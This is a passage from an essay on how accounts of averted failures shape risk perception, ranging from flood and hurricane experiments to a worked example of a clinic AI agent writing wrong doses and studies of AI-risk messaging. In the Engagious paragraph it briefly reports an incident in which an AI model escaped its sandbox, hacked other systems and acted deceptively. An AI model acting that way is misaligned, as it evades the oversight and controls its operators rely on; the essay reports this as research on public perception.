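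Chance decided all of these outcomes, so luck was constant while distance varied. Players responded to distance, and a near miss made them slightly more cautious, the reverse of the near-miss effect. But every near miss in this game left blackened houses next door, so it resembled the version of the hurricane story with conspicuous damage, which the original team would also expect to prevent complacency. No player saw a storm head for the village and turn away, so the game didn't reproduce the harmless escape that reassured people in the hurricane experiments. It also didn't test framing, since nobody read two accounts of the same event.

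Some of the moves were also not really cautious, because houses in the same village had the same odds and moving to a neighbouring one gained a player nothing. Of the 681 players who suffered a direct hit, 474 moved after their first one, and 185 of those stayed in the same village. The near-miss figures combine moves within a village and moves to another village. Since the odds were on the screen, a neighbour's bad luck gave players no new information about their own risk, so their reaction looks more like a change in how risky their situation felt than a recalculation. The players were also students playing for a bonus of roughly $2.50, and they may have moved partly out of curiosity or boredom.

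### Readers who won't accept that it was close

Some readers will reject even an accurate description of how close an escape was. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, asked professional observers of world politics about claims that history had almost gone differently. These experts tended to reject such claims when they undermined their preferred understanding of the past, especially if they scored high on a need for closure and simplicity. The paper's subtitle, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", also describes the opposite defence, in which experts welcome a close call because it suggests that their own view nearly came true.

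Tetlock's findings on experts seem to conflict with those on the dart-watchers, who were readier to say "almost" about an outcome they hadn't expected. This may be because the dart-watchers had nothing at stake. An engineer who has insisted for five years that the clinics' agent is safe will probably find reasons why the messages would never have reached patients, and a long-standing critic will find reasons why they were certain to. Both may know more about the system than the reporter does, but that doesn't guarantee they will judge the closeness fairly.

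*A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire that examines the same problem in terms of personality. After testing, the researchers kept 10 of the original 21 items. They compared the results with scales for risk taking and for locus of control (how far people believe that they control what happens to them) to check that the new scale measured something distinct. They then used it to predict how people would respond to a near-miss disaster scenario, and concluded that responses depend on the reader's own tendency as well as on the event.

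This work studies differences among people rather than among texts, so it tests neither framing nor the basic near-miss effect. It does affect how to read the framing experiments, because random assignment keeps their comparisons fair but their results are still averages. Suppose a vulnerability account makes half of its readers 20 percentage points more likely to evacuate and has no effect on the other half. The experiment will show an average gain of 10 points, though no reader changed by that amount.

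### A river that stayed in its bed

The most direct outside check on the near-miss effect comes from Italy, where researchers studied a real escape from flooding. The Seveso river runs through a channel under northern Milan and often overflows after heavy rain. It flooded the city 104 times between 1976 and 2016. In late October 2018 an exceptionally severe storm caused floods and landslides across northern Italy, but the Seveso did not flood.

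In *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation*, Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues (2023) recruited people through neighbourhood Facebook groups and analysed the answers of 241, of whom 151 lived in areas the river floods. Everyone read a short description of the river and its history of flooding. A randomly chosen group then read that the river had not overflowed in the recent storm, even though the weather had caused disasters nearby, and saw a photograph of the dry riverbed. The others saw a map of the river instead.

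People who read about the escape rated the risk of flooding at 3.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.47 among those who didn't. The gap is about two-fifths of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 8 times in 1,000. Perceived risk fell more in flood-prone areas (from 4.44 to 3.77) than elsewhere (from 4.52 to 4.16), but the study was too small to distinguish that difference from chance. The study confirms the basic effect with a different team, country and hazard. It doesn't test framing, because it used only one account of the escape. Perceived risk fell even though that account mentioned disasters nearby, which might have made people feel vulnerable.

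The evidence on precautions is much weaker. According to the abstract, participants who read about the near miss were less prone to protect themselves, but their stated intentions to take protective measures or buy insurance did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. In the flood-prone areas, the average intention to take protective measures was 3.04 after the near-miss text and 2.99 without it. For buying insurance, it was 2.08 after the text and 2.40 without it.

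Bogani and colleagues based their claim on an indirect effect, which they estimated by multiplying three links in a chain. The near-miss text lowered perceived risk by 0.60 points. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.48 more points of expected damage, and each extra point of expected damage went with 0.59 more points of intention to take protective measures. The product is about −0.17 points on a seven-point scale. As with optimism in the 2015 experiments, only the first link comes from random assignment, and people who already plan to flood-proof their homes may expect more damage for other reasons. The estimated effect outside this chain was 0.13 points in the opposite direction. It was not distinguishable from zero, but it offset most of the −0.17, which is why the averages hardly differ.

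The same caution applies to the second half of the study, a computer simulation of 1,615 households deciding whether to insure. Average yearly flood damage was about €94,300 when the simulated households had near-miss attitudes and about €89,400 when they did not. The researchers based the households' attitudes on the survey's insurance answers, which had not differed significantly between the two conditions. They also took the near-miss figures from people in flood-prone areas and the comparison figures from people in safe areas. Running the simulation a hundred times reliably shows what follows from those inputs, but it doesn't make the inputs themselves more reliable.

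### Did people misjudge the likelihood, the damage or only the feeling?

The previous section described a disagreement about whether a harmless escape makes a disaster seem less likely or less severe. Dillon favoured severity, but the Milan results fit a change in perceived likelihood better. The near-miss text lowered people's answers to the two questions about risk, which were whether floods would become more frequent and whether the river was likely to overflow the next time it rained heavily. It had no significant effect on their answers about how likely a flood was to damage homes and public places.

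It also makes the participants look more reasonable. They read about an exceptionally heavy storm after which the river did not overflow, and were asked what would happen after the next one. Updating on this should have lowered their estimate a little. Unlike the hurricane scenarios with stated odds, this one gave people no official probability that should have outweighed a single storm. Bogani and colleagues treat the lower estimate as an error because, they argue, chance had prevented the flood. But a resident would want to estimate how often chance will prevent a flood, and a heavy storm without one is some evidence about that.

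*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) found a different result in Florida. Interviewers telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone areas between 29 August and 2 September 2019, while forecasters thought that Dorian might strike the state. The hurricane never made landfall there. Several months later, 255 of the same people answered a second survey. Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, a small but statistically significant drop (p = 0.017). Their concern about the consequences of flooding and their estimates of its yearly probability and the repair bill did not change significantly.

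This is the only one of these studies to follow people through a real escape, and the escape seems to have affected their feelings more than their probability estimates. Similarly, as the storm approached, people were more worried and concerned when Dorian was stronger, but the probability they gave for a flood at home barely changed. This supports the distinction between felt and calculated risk that Dillon and Tinsley drew in 2008. Most of the Florida residents seem to have kept the two separate, since 80% put the yearly chance of a flood at their home at 1 in 100 or higher, but 59% disagreed that they were worried about one. The contrast with Milan may be due to the questions, since the Italians judged the next heavy rain and the Floridians judged an ordinary year.

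The Florida survey can't show that the near miss caused the drop in worry. People worry more with a hurricane offshore than they do months later, whether it hit them, missed them or was never heading their way. A comparison group from a coast that Dorian had not threatened would have helped separate the two explanations. De Wolf and colleagues also found that people were more willing to take risks after the storm than during it, whereas Dillon and Tinsley's hurricane stories left that willingness unchanged. The rise probably reflects the strain people were under at the first interview more than any lesson from the escape. The survey did not compare descriptions of the storm, so it bears only loosely on the basic effect and not on the effect of how an event is described.

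### How far other teams have repeated the result

A direct replication repeats an experiment with the same materials and new participants. The Milan experiment tested the near-miss effect with new materials, and none of its participants read a vulnerability account. Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which prevents them from later choosing whichever comparison came out well. One of the seven datasets in the simulated-disaster study, covering 242 players, was a registered replication, but of earlier findings about how feedback on other villages affects people's choices, not of the near-miss effect.

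Preregistration would matter in a study like the Milan one, which tested four outcomes and found an effect of the near-miss text on one. If four independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%. The effect on perceived risk is unlikely to be a false alarm from testing several outcomes, because perceived risk was the outcome in the main hypothesis and the p-value of 0.008 is still only 0.032 after a strict correction that multiplies it by four. The claim that near misses reduce precautions is more vulnerable to this error, because the Milan data support it only through the indirect chain.

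None of these outside studies compared a vulnerability account with a resilience account. Cui and colleagues came closest, by changing the reason the accident stopped. The Milan team confirmed the reassuring half of the pattern. The evidence that emphasizing what nearly happened can undo that reassurance still comes only from the team that proposed the idea.

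## When is an averted failure real evidence of danger?

The experiments measure how much an account of a near miss changes people's perception of the risk. Judging which account misled them also requires knowing how much their perception should have changed, which depends on what they already knew about the hazard.

### Two audiences for one near miss

Sandman argued that safety professionals and everyone else interpret the same near-miss story differently because they start with different knowledge. Professionals know roughly how many near misses a dangerous practice produces for each accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical plant has one explosion for every 20 times a tank nearly explodes. If near misses rise from 10 a year to 20, the plant will average one explosion a year instead of one every two years, so someone who knows the ratio sees each extra near miss as bad news.

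The plant's workers don't know how often a near miss turns into an accident. Their only evidence is that the tank has "almost exploded" 200 times and has never exploded. Sandman thought it rational for them to conclude that the near misses weren't so near after all. Telling them about the 201st as a warning therefore gives them another reason to relax.

They shouldn't relax completely, though. If they began with no idea of the ratio, 200 harmless escapes would lower their estimate of the chance that the next one causes an explosion to about 1 in 200. But 200 escapes over ten years is 20 a year, so they should still expect an explosion about once a decade. They could have reached roughly the same estimate just from ten years without an explosion. Professionals are prone to a different mistake, which is to think that a plant with many near misses is "overdue" for an accident. Sandman called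 this one of two gambler's fallacies. The near misses show that the risk is high, but the risk doesn't grow with each one.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) uses playing cards to explain when an outcome teaches you the odds. Drawing from an unknown deck tells you something about its proportion of red cards, but if you know the deck is ordinary and put each card back, you learn nothing from a draw. The plant's workers don't know the odds, so they can learn from what happens. The hurricane participants who read the odds of damage had less to learn from a single earlier storm, so their reaction to it is harder to defend.

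Nobody knows the odds of disaster from AI agents very well. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD found that regulations and databases disagree on whether a near miss counts as an AI incident and whether there must be actual harm. Without an agreed count of near misses, even a specialist can't say how many occur for each disaster. So a member of the public who is unconcerned by the tenth story of a contained AI failure may be reasoning as Sandman's workers do, with about as much justification.

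A ratio learned from experience can also go out of date. Sandman's example was hospital infection control. Every nurse has broken a protocol without anyone getting infected, and many have concluded that such lapses are usually harmless. In 2014 Ebola, which makes lapses far more dangerous, reached a Dallas hospital and infected two nurses. Similarly, an office that has watched an AI agent make harmless mistakes for a year has learned how that agent behaves with its current permissions, which may not show how dangerous its mistakes would be once it can send payments.

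### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Before the clinics' bad night, somebody decided to let the agent send messages without a dose filter. That decision was equally good or bad whether or not the phone network failed. People who think better of it because nobody was hurt are showing outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out even when the outcome gives them no new information about its quality.

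Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a patient's pain and add five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. When the operation succeeded, the average rating was 0.85. When the patient died, it was −0.05. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students knew the odds both times, so the death gave them no new information about whether the physician had chosen well. In another of the paper's experiments, people who said that outcomes shouldn't count were still influenced by them.

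Twenty students is a tiny sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, also found that outcomes affect how people rate decisions. In this version, each person rated only one outcome. The NASA staff and students who rated a lucky project manager almost as highly as a successful one seem to have made the same error.

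Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome makes people think it had been more likely all along. After a harmless night, a manager may show both biases, thinking that the messages were never likely to go out and that leaving out the filter was fine regardless of the odds.

Baron and Hershey accepted that if you don't know what a decision-maker knew, the outcome is some evidence of whether the decision was sound. They thought this inference especially reasonable when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. Outsiders who can't see an AI developer's logs are in a similar position. They can reasonably take some comfort from the lack of harm until they learn that a broken phone network prevented the harm.

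### The coin that teeters

A record without disasters can leave out a great deal of evidence about danger. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on the risk of nuclear war, Martin Hellman asked readers to imagine each year since 1955 as a coin toss, with heads for a nuclear war and tails for none. The coin had come up tails 66 times in a row, but we can't infer much about the chance of heads from that alone. Hellman suggested watching how the coin fell. If it dropped flat on tails every time, it is probably weighted heavily towards tails, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, heads is more likely than the record suggests. In Hellman's view, it teetered in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

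The coin comparison is a partial answer to the plant's workers, who were counting averted failures. A near miss also comes with details, some of which indicate how close it came to being an accident.

Hellman's example from engineering was Concorde. Until July 2000, no passenger had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner. Then a tyre burst on the runway, ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Because the first two of these four steps had already happened repeatedly, an analyst could have estimated the risk of the last two from fires on other aircraft. The example is good, but it was chosen with hindsight. Air France had found cracks in the wings of four Concordes the day before the crash, and Concordes had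 lost parts of their control surfaces in flight several times. If a wing had failed instead, people would now cite the cracks as the missed warning.

Engineers at nuclear plants try to avoid this by scoring events before anyone knows which will matter. According to *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021), they take a model of the plant, set the probability of whatever went wrong to one, and recalculate the chance of damage to the reactor core. The result is an estimate of how much protection remained.

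Most near misses still had a lot of protection left. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 165 event reports from American plants in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of them and identified ten "precursors", including one that the plant had not reported. An event usually counts as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million. When a reactor in South Texas lost its outside power in July 2024 and the emergency generators started, the chance was 4 in a million. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so a headline that counted 74 close calls would be accurate but give readers almost no idea of the danger.

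The answer also depends on which step toward failure an analyst counts. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, estimated that failing heat-shield tiles would destroy a space shuttle about once in 1,000 flights. Her estimate drew on tiles that technicians had found to be poorly glued. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) recounts that NASA apparently thought the study had overstated the risk, since a number of flights had passed without the loss of a tile, and had a contractor redo the analysis. The contractor counted only tiles that had come off in flight, not those found poorly glued. One tile had come off in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more came off, it went back to about 1 in 1,000.

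### One failure in one year

A worked example, with invented numbers, shows how much should depend on what stopped a failure. The expected number of disasters a year is a product of three things:

disaster rate = rate of dangerous failures × chance that the barrier fails × chance that luck also fails

At the clinics, a dangerous failure is a night when the agent writes wrong doses. Suppose that this time a dose filter serves as the barrier, and luck is anything unplanned that keeps the messages from patients. The chance that luck fails is fixed at 0.5, so half the failures that get past the filter do no harm. This overstates the effect of luck, since phone networks are rarely down half the time. The chance of a dangerous failure and the chance that the filter misses it are both uncertain, and a careful reader starts with a belief about each.

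The reader's belief about the failure rate is a Gamma(*a*, *b*) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about how often something happens. It is equivalent to having already watched the agent for *b* years and counted *a* failures, so the average rate is *a*/*b* per year. A reader who thinks failures are rare starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, which is an average of one failure in ten years, and changes their mind easily. A reader who knows that failures are common starts with *a* = 100 and *b* = 100, which is an average of one failure a year, and is much more confident in that rate.

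The barrier's chance of failing is first modeled with a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and so averages one half. After testing, the estimated chance of failure is (failures + 1) / (tests + 2). *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a common approach in safety work. After a single test, the estimated chance that the barrier fails next time is 1/3 if it held and 2/3 if it didn't.

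Now one dangerous failure happens in one year, and no patient comes to harm.

The reader who thought failures were rare started with a disaster rate of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 per year, or one disaster in 40 years. That reader has now seen the equivalent of 2 failures in 11 years, so the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.18. If the filter stopped the messages, the disaster rate becomes 0.18 × 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.030. If the filter let them through and only luck prevented a disaster, the rate becomes 0.18 × 2/3 × 0.5, or about 0.061, which is one disaster in 16 or 17 years.

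The reader who knew that failures were common began with an estimated disaster rate of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This reader expected one more failure in one more year, so the estimated failure rate stays at 1 and only the belief about the filter changes. The estimated disaster rate falls to 0.17 if the filter held and rises to 0.33 if it didn't.

Many people first hear of an incident before anyone knows what stopped it. Under the starting beliefs, the filter would stop 50 of every 100 dangerous failures, luck would stop 25 and 25 would become disasters. The filter would therefore account for two-thirds of the harmless outcomes and luck for one-third, so a reader who knows only that nobody was hurt should weight the two answers in those proportions.

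| Starting belief about dangerous failures | Before the event | Barrier held | Only luck held | Cause unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare (about one in ten years) | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| Common (about one a year) | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

For both readers, the disaster rate is twice as high if only luck prevented a disaster. No adjective in a news story conveys that much information, which is a reason to say in the first paragraph what stopped the failure.

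The reader who thought failures were rare should be a little more worried even when the filter worked, because learning that the agent writes tenfold doses at all outweighs learning that the filter catches them. A company that expects "our safeguards worked" to reassure this reader is expecting the wrong reaction. The same statement should reassure someone who already knew the agent made these errors, as the person writing the company's statements probably did.

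Vulnerability framing can mislead as badly. If the filter held but an advocate writes only that 9,000 patients almost received the wrong dose, a reader may think that only luck prevented it. That reader would estimate 0.061 when the right answer is 0.030, or 0.33 when it is 0.17. Resilience framing of a lucky escape makes the estimate too low, and for a reader who knew that failures were common, the estimate falls when it should rise.

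### Where the model gives out

The model multiplies its three numbers, which is correct only if they are independent. If a software update both misplaces the decimal point and corrupts the prescription records that the filter checks against, the filter fails on exactly the nights when the clinics need it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises this problem for AI safety techniques. If developers stack several safeguards that fail independently, the chance that all fail at once can be as low as one in ten billion, but a shared weakness can make that figure meaningless. Dependence also affects the count of failures. If 300 clinic chains run the same agent, one bad update could cause 300 dangerous failures on the same night, which the model would treat as independent.

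The model also leaves out repairs. Maintenance errors at one airline occasionally made the wing flaps on a popular type of airliner drop on one side during flight. This had never caused an accident because it had never happened at a critical moment. Paté-Cornell and a student calculated the chance that it would happen at take-off, at landing or in bad weather, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure. Passengers who read about the old failures today should worry much less than the failures alone would justify. In the worked example, if a lucky escape is followed by a repair that halves the rate of failures, the first reader's estimate is 0.030, the same as if the filter had held.

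Correcting a decimal-point error tells you little about an agent's other errors, even if the correction reaches every copy. Robohub's *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018) was more optimistic about self-driving cars, claiming that each crash shows a way in which they will never crash again, though it admitted that this isn't wholly true. After the 1990 tile study, NASA raised technicians' pay and inspected the riskiest tiles first, among other changes. But in 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up after debris struck the edge of its left wing, which was made of a different material that the study had mostly not examined.

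The hardest problem is that people disagree about what was luck. The model assumes everyone knows that luck fails half the time. If a reader is as unsure about luck as about the filter, a lucky escape is also evidence that luck is dependable, and the second reader's estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.22 instead of rising to 0.33. That inference would be silly for a phone network, whose reliability is well known, but less so for a river like Milan's Seveso.

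In Hellman's own case, people who had sat in the same meetings disagreed widely about the risk. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and another adviser thought there was no real risk. One such crisis in 66 years implies about a 0.5–0.8% chance of war a year on Kennedy's figures and 0.015% on Bundy's, which is 30 to 50 times lower.

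None of them had all the facts, either. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers forced a Soviet submarine to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a crew member's account that became public 40 years later, the captain ordered the crew to arm the torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman thought it reasonable to put the chance of its use at something like 25%, since one of the two officers wanted to fire. Someone else could say that a second officer is there to restrain a captain under strain, and so count this as a safeguard that worked.

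Some near misses go unreported and so are never disputed. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, described two aircraft that came dangerously close over New York's LaGuardia Airport. The air traffic controllers didn't report the event because it didn't meet the formal definition of an operational error.

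## Would the same framing change how people see AI?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read different accounts of the same averted AI failure and then say how dangerous they think AI is. The reactor study comes closest. But researchers have tested how headlines, articles, stories and slogans about AI risk affect readers. Those tests show roughly how much a text can change opinions about AI, and whether the change comes from its wording or its content.

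### How far can a text move people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms such as biased decisions, or its benefits. A control group read none. People who read about the threat to humanity's survival rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, and they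 found no consistent sign that it does.

Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and they came to suspect that the answers mixed likelihood with impact. Any study of near misses should avoid this flaw. When they asked about the two separately, people rated a catastrophe as less likely than immediate harms but about as serious if it happened. If that still holds, a story about a contained AI failure has more room to change perceived likelihood than perceived severity, whereas Dillon thought that hurricane stories worked by changing perceived severity.

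Longer texts seem to change people's views more. In May 2024 researchers gave 877 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on the dangers of AI, gave 829 an article of similar length on its benefits, and gave 1,330 only a definition of AI. All then rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life on a seven-point scale. Compared with the definition alone, the article on dangers lowered the average rating by 0.80 points and the article on benefits raised it by 0.40. The article on dangers also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits did not reduce it.

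Participants in the experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* read only a single sentence. Of those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, 59% supported developing it, compared with 55% of those who read that it could spell the end of humanity and 58% of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference.

In the experiment with the long articles, bad news had twice the effect of good news. In the hurricane experiments, it was the reassuring story that clearly changed what people did. Framing may work differently for AI than for storms, but nobody checked that the two AI articles were equally strong, and a vague promise of better health care is easier to dismiss than a description of surveillance.

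A study of factory robots is closer to the question of safety. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) had 1,150 German participants each read one of six mock newspaper articles, favourable or unfavourable, about robots that work alongside people. In the pair about safety, the favourable article reported that assembly robots reduce accidents. The slant changed how risky, useful and valuable people thought the robots were. Because every participant read an article, the study can't show whether the favourable ones reassured people or the unfavourable ones alarmed them.

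### Is it the wording or the content?

These texts made opposite claims about AI, but a newspaper choosing between vulnerability and resilience framing describes the same event either way. The evidence that wording alone matters is weaker.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same articles with and without language that makes AI sound human. One version said that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, the 815 participants answered questions such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether humans might lose control of it. The pooled evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

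A fifth group of 97 people did change their opinions after reading articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. They came to see AI's effect on society as worse and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is surprising given what they had read. However, the group was small, and the researchers asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading.

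Vivid detail is partly a matter of wording and partly of content. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the rest gave statistics on the scale of the same problem. Every story raised concern, but the single-victim stories raised it slightly more (b = −0.06 for the statistical stories, p = 0.016). With a sample of that size, that p-value implies a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Ward's team thought vividness explained the difference, although one chart's caption labels the statistical stories as the more vivid ones, presumably by mistake.

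The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was also the only hypothetical one. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to describe a near miss vividly, because the harm in a near miss didn't happen either.

Vividness doesn't always help, though. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last. One mental health message, a first-person line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. Overall, the theme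 mattered more than how the message presented it.

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Their method supports a narrower conclusion, because asking people to choose between four messages shows only the messages' relative strength. The extinction message could rank last and still make every reader more worried. The test also predates the AI incidents of 2026, which seem to have changed what campaigners can cite in an extinction message.

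Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that reactions to AI risk changed within three weeks. Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions moment by moment. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as evidence of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model got out of its sandbox (a closed-off environment for running software), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the risks that earlier groups had thought implausible now seemed real.

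This is the nearest thing to a test with a real AI incident, but it wasn't an experiment, because Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other things between rounds, including adding an open admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. Every August group heard the same account of the incident, so the test can't show how people would have responded to a calmer one. Engagious also presented the episode as one of "actual harm". The test is evidence that an incident is more persuasive than an executive's warning, but that is again a difference in content rather than framing.

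### How AI differs from a storm

**Readers hear of the event second-hand.** Participants in the hurricane experiments decided what to do about an imagined home in the storm's path, but most people who read about a failed AI agent have never dealt with the organisation that ran it. This should weaken both framings, because a disaster avoided at a distant company gives readers little reason to feel either safer or more at risk themselves.

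A text can shorten that distance. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which an unfamiliar event happens to them. In two preregistered experiments, 1,007 Americans considered cuts to science funding and 894 people considered a cyberattack on satellites. Writing the personal story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Policy attitudes shifted less reliably, with gains of 0.16 and 0.54. The increase in closeness was 0.55 standard deviations among people who knew little about science funding and 0.16 among those who knew more. Participants in the science study spent about six minutes writing, so a newspaper paragraph would probably do much less.

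**Readers don't know the base rate.** People who live with hurricanes have forecasts and long records to go by, and research reviewed in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found that in high-risk areas their view of the danger often agrees well with that of experts. But in the paper's own study of 71 AI scenarios, 119 academic experts saw lower risks than 1,110 members of the public did. That leaves readers without an agreed figure for judging a single incident.

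In the previous section's worked example, the reader who thought dangerous failures were rare should worry more after hearing of one, even if a filter stopped it. Both framings are therefore more alarming to people who don't know the base rate. Such people could even become more worried after hearing of a contained AI failure than if they had heard of none, the reverse of the near-miss effect.

Stories about contained failures should raise perceived risk less when the failure is familiar. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans using scenarios based on publicly reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of faults that show up in an AI's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin with developers' choices, such as how they collect data. These people would learn little from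 a story about a chatbot that made something up, beyond the fact that nobody was hurt. Like the reader who already thought failures common, they may well relax.

**Readers have no precautions of their own to take.** People who decide that a hurricane isn't a serious threat avoid the expense and trouble of evacuating, so they have a motive to believe the reassuring version. Newspaper readers don't have that motive when they decide whether AI agents are safe, so a close call that ended harmlessly should reassure them less. An alarming close call might also worry them less, if people push away frightening news that they can't act on, as Trippenbach and colleagues think they do with extinction. In Ward's study, however, how controllable the risk seemed explained almost none of the difference between the stories.

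The lack of a personal precaution also changes what researchers can measure. Evacuation and insurance have no close equivalent for AI, except that people who use AI agents can withdraw the agents' permissions. Researchers usually measure support for regulation instead, which has little room to rise. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 American adults think it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. Participants in Engagious's July focus groups supported six specific rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A vulnerability account could therefore raise perceived risk a good deal and hardly change support for rules.

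**Readers may see an agent with aims.** If people think an AI was trying to do something, a single success by a barrier should reassure them less, since the AI, unlike a hurricane, might look for a gap and try again. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people defined AI in their own words. One of the four themes in their answers was that AI is a sentient, autonomous entity. In the August focus groups, participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

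Two findings suggest that the framing would increase alarm only slightly. Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding language barely changed opinions, so writing that an agent "decided" to send the messages probably matters less than what the agent did. Participants in the terrorism studies also discounted a failed attack, even though it was deliberate.

**Readers often hear about an AI failure from the company responsible.** Weather forecasters aren't responsible for the hurricanes they report. When a developer announces that its safeguards worked, readers have a reason to discount the claim, and many are inclined to. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in five countries in which 42% of the public thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they did. This distrust should weaken resilience framing most.

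A company that admits it was lucky might be more believable, since the admission is against its own interest. But conservatives in the July focus groups were unmoved when the heads of AI companies warned about their own products, so such admissions don't persuade everyone. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) may lead to a direct comparison of sources. It contains data, but no results, from an experiment that showed 635 Chinese adults an AI risk as reported by one of six sources, including scientists, governments, traditional media and AI companies.

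**Readers may already hold firm views.** Tetlock's experts resisted close calls that conflicted with their views, and people with settled opinions about AI would probably do the same. Firm views should shrink every framing effect, but so far they seem less common than one might expect. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and wrote that AI "has not become a strongly polarizing political issue in advanced democracies". In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but high concern isn't the same as a firm view, and concerned people can still become more concerned.

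Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The median attendee put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development at 50% before the event and 70% afterwards, and newcomers to the subject shifted most. The attendees had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about the general public. It does show that people who are already very worried can become more so.

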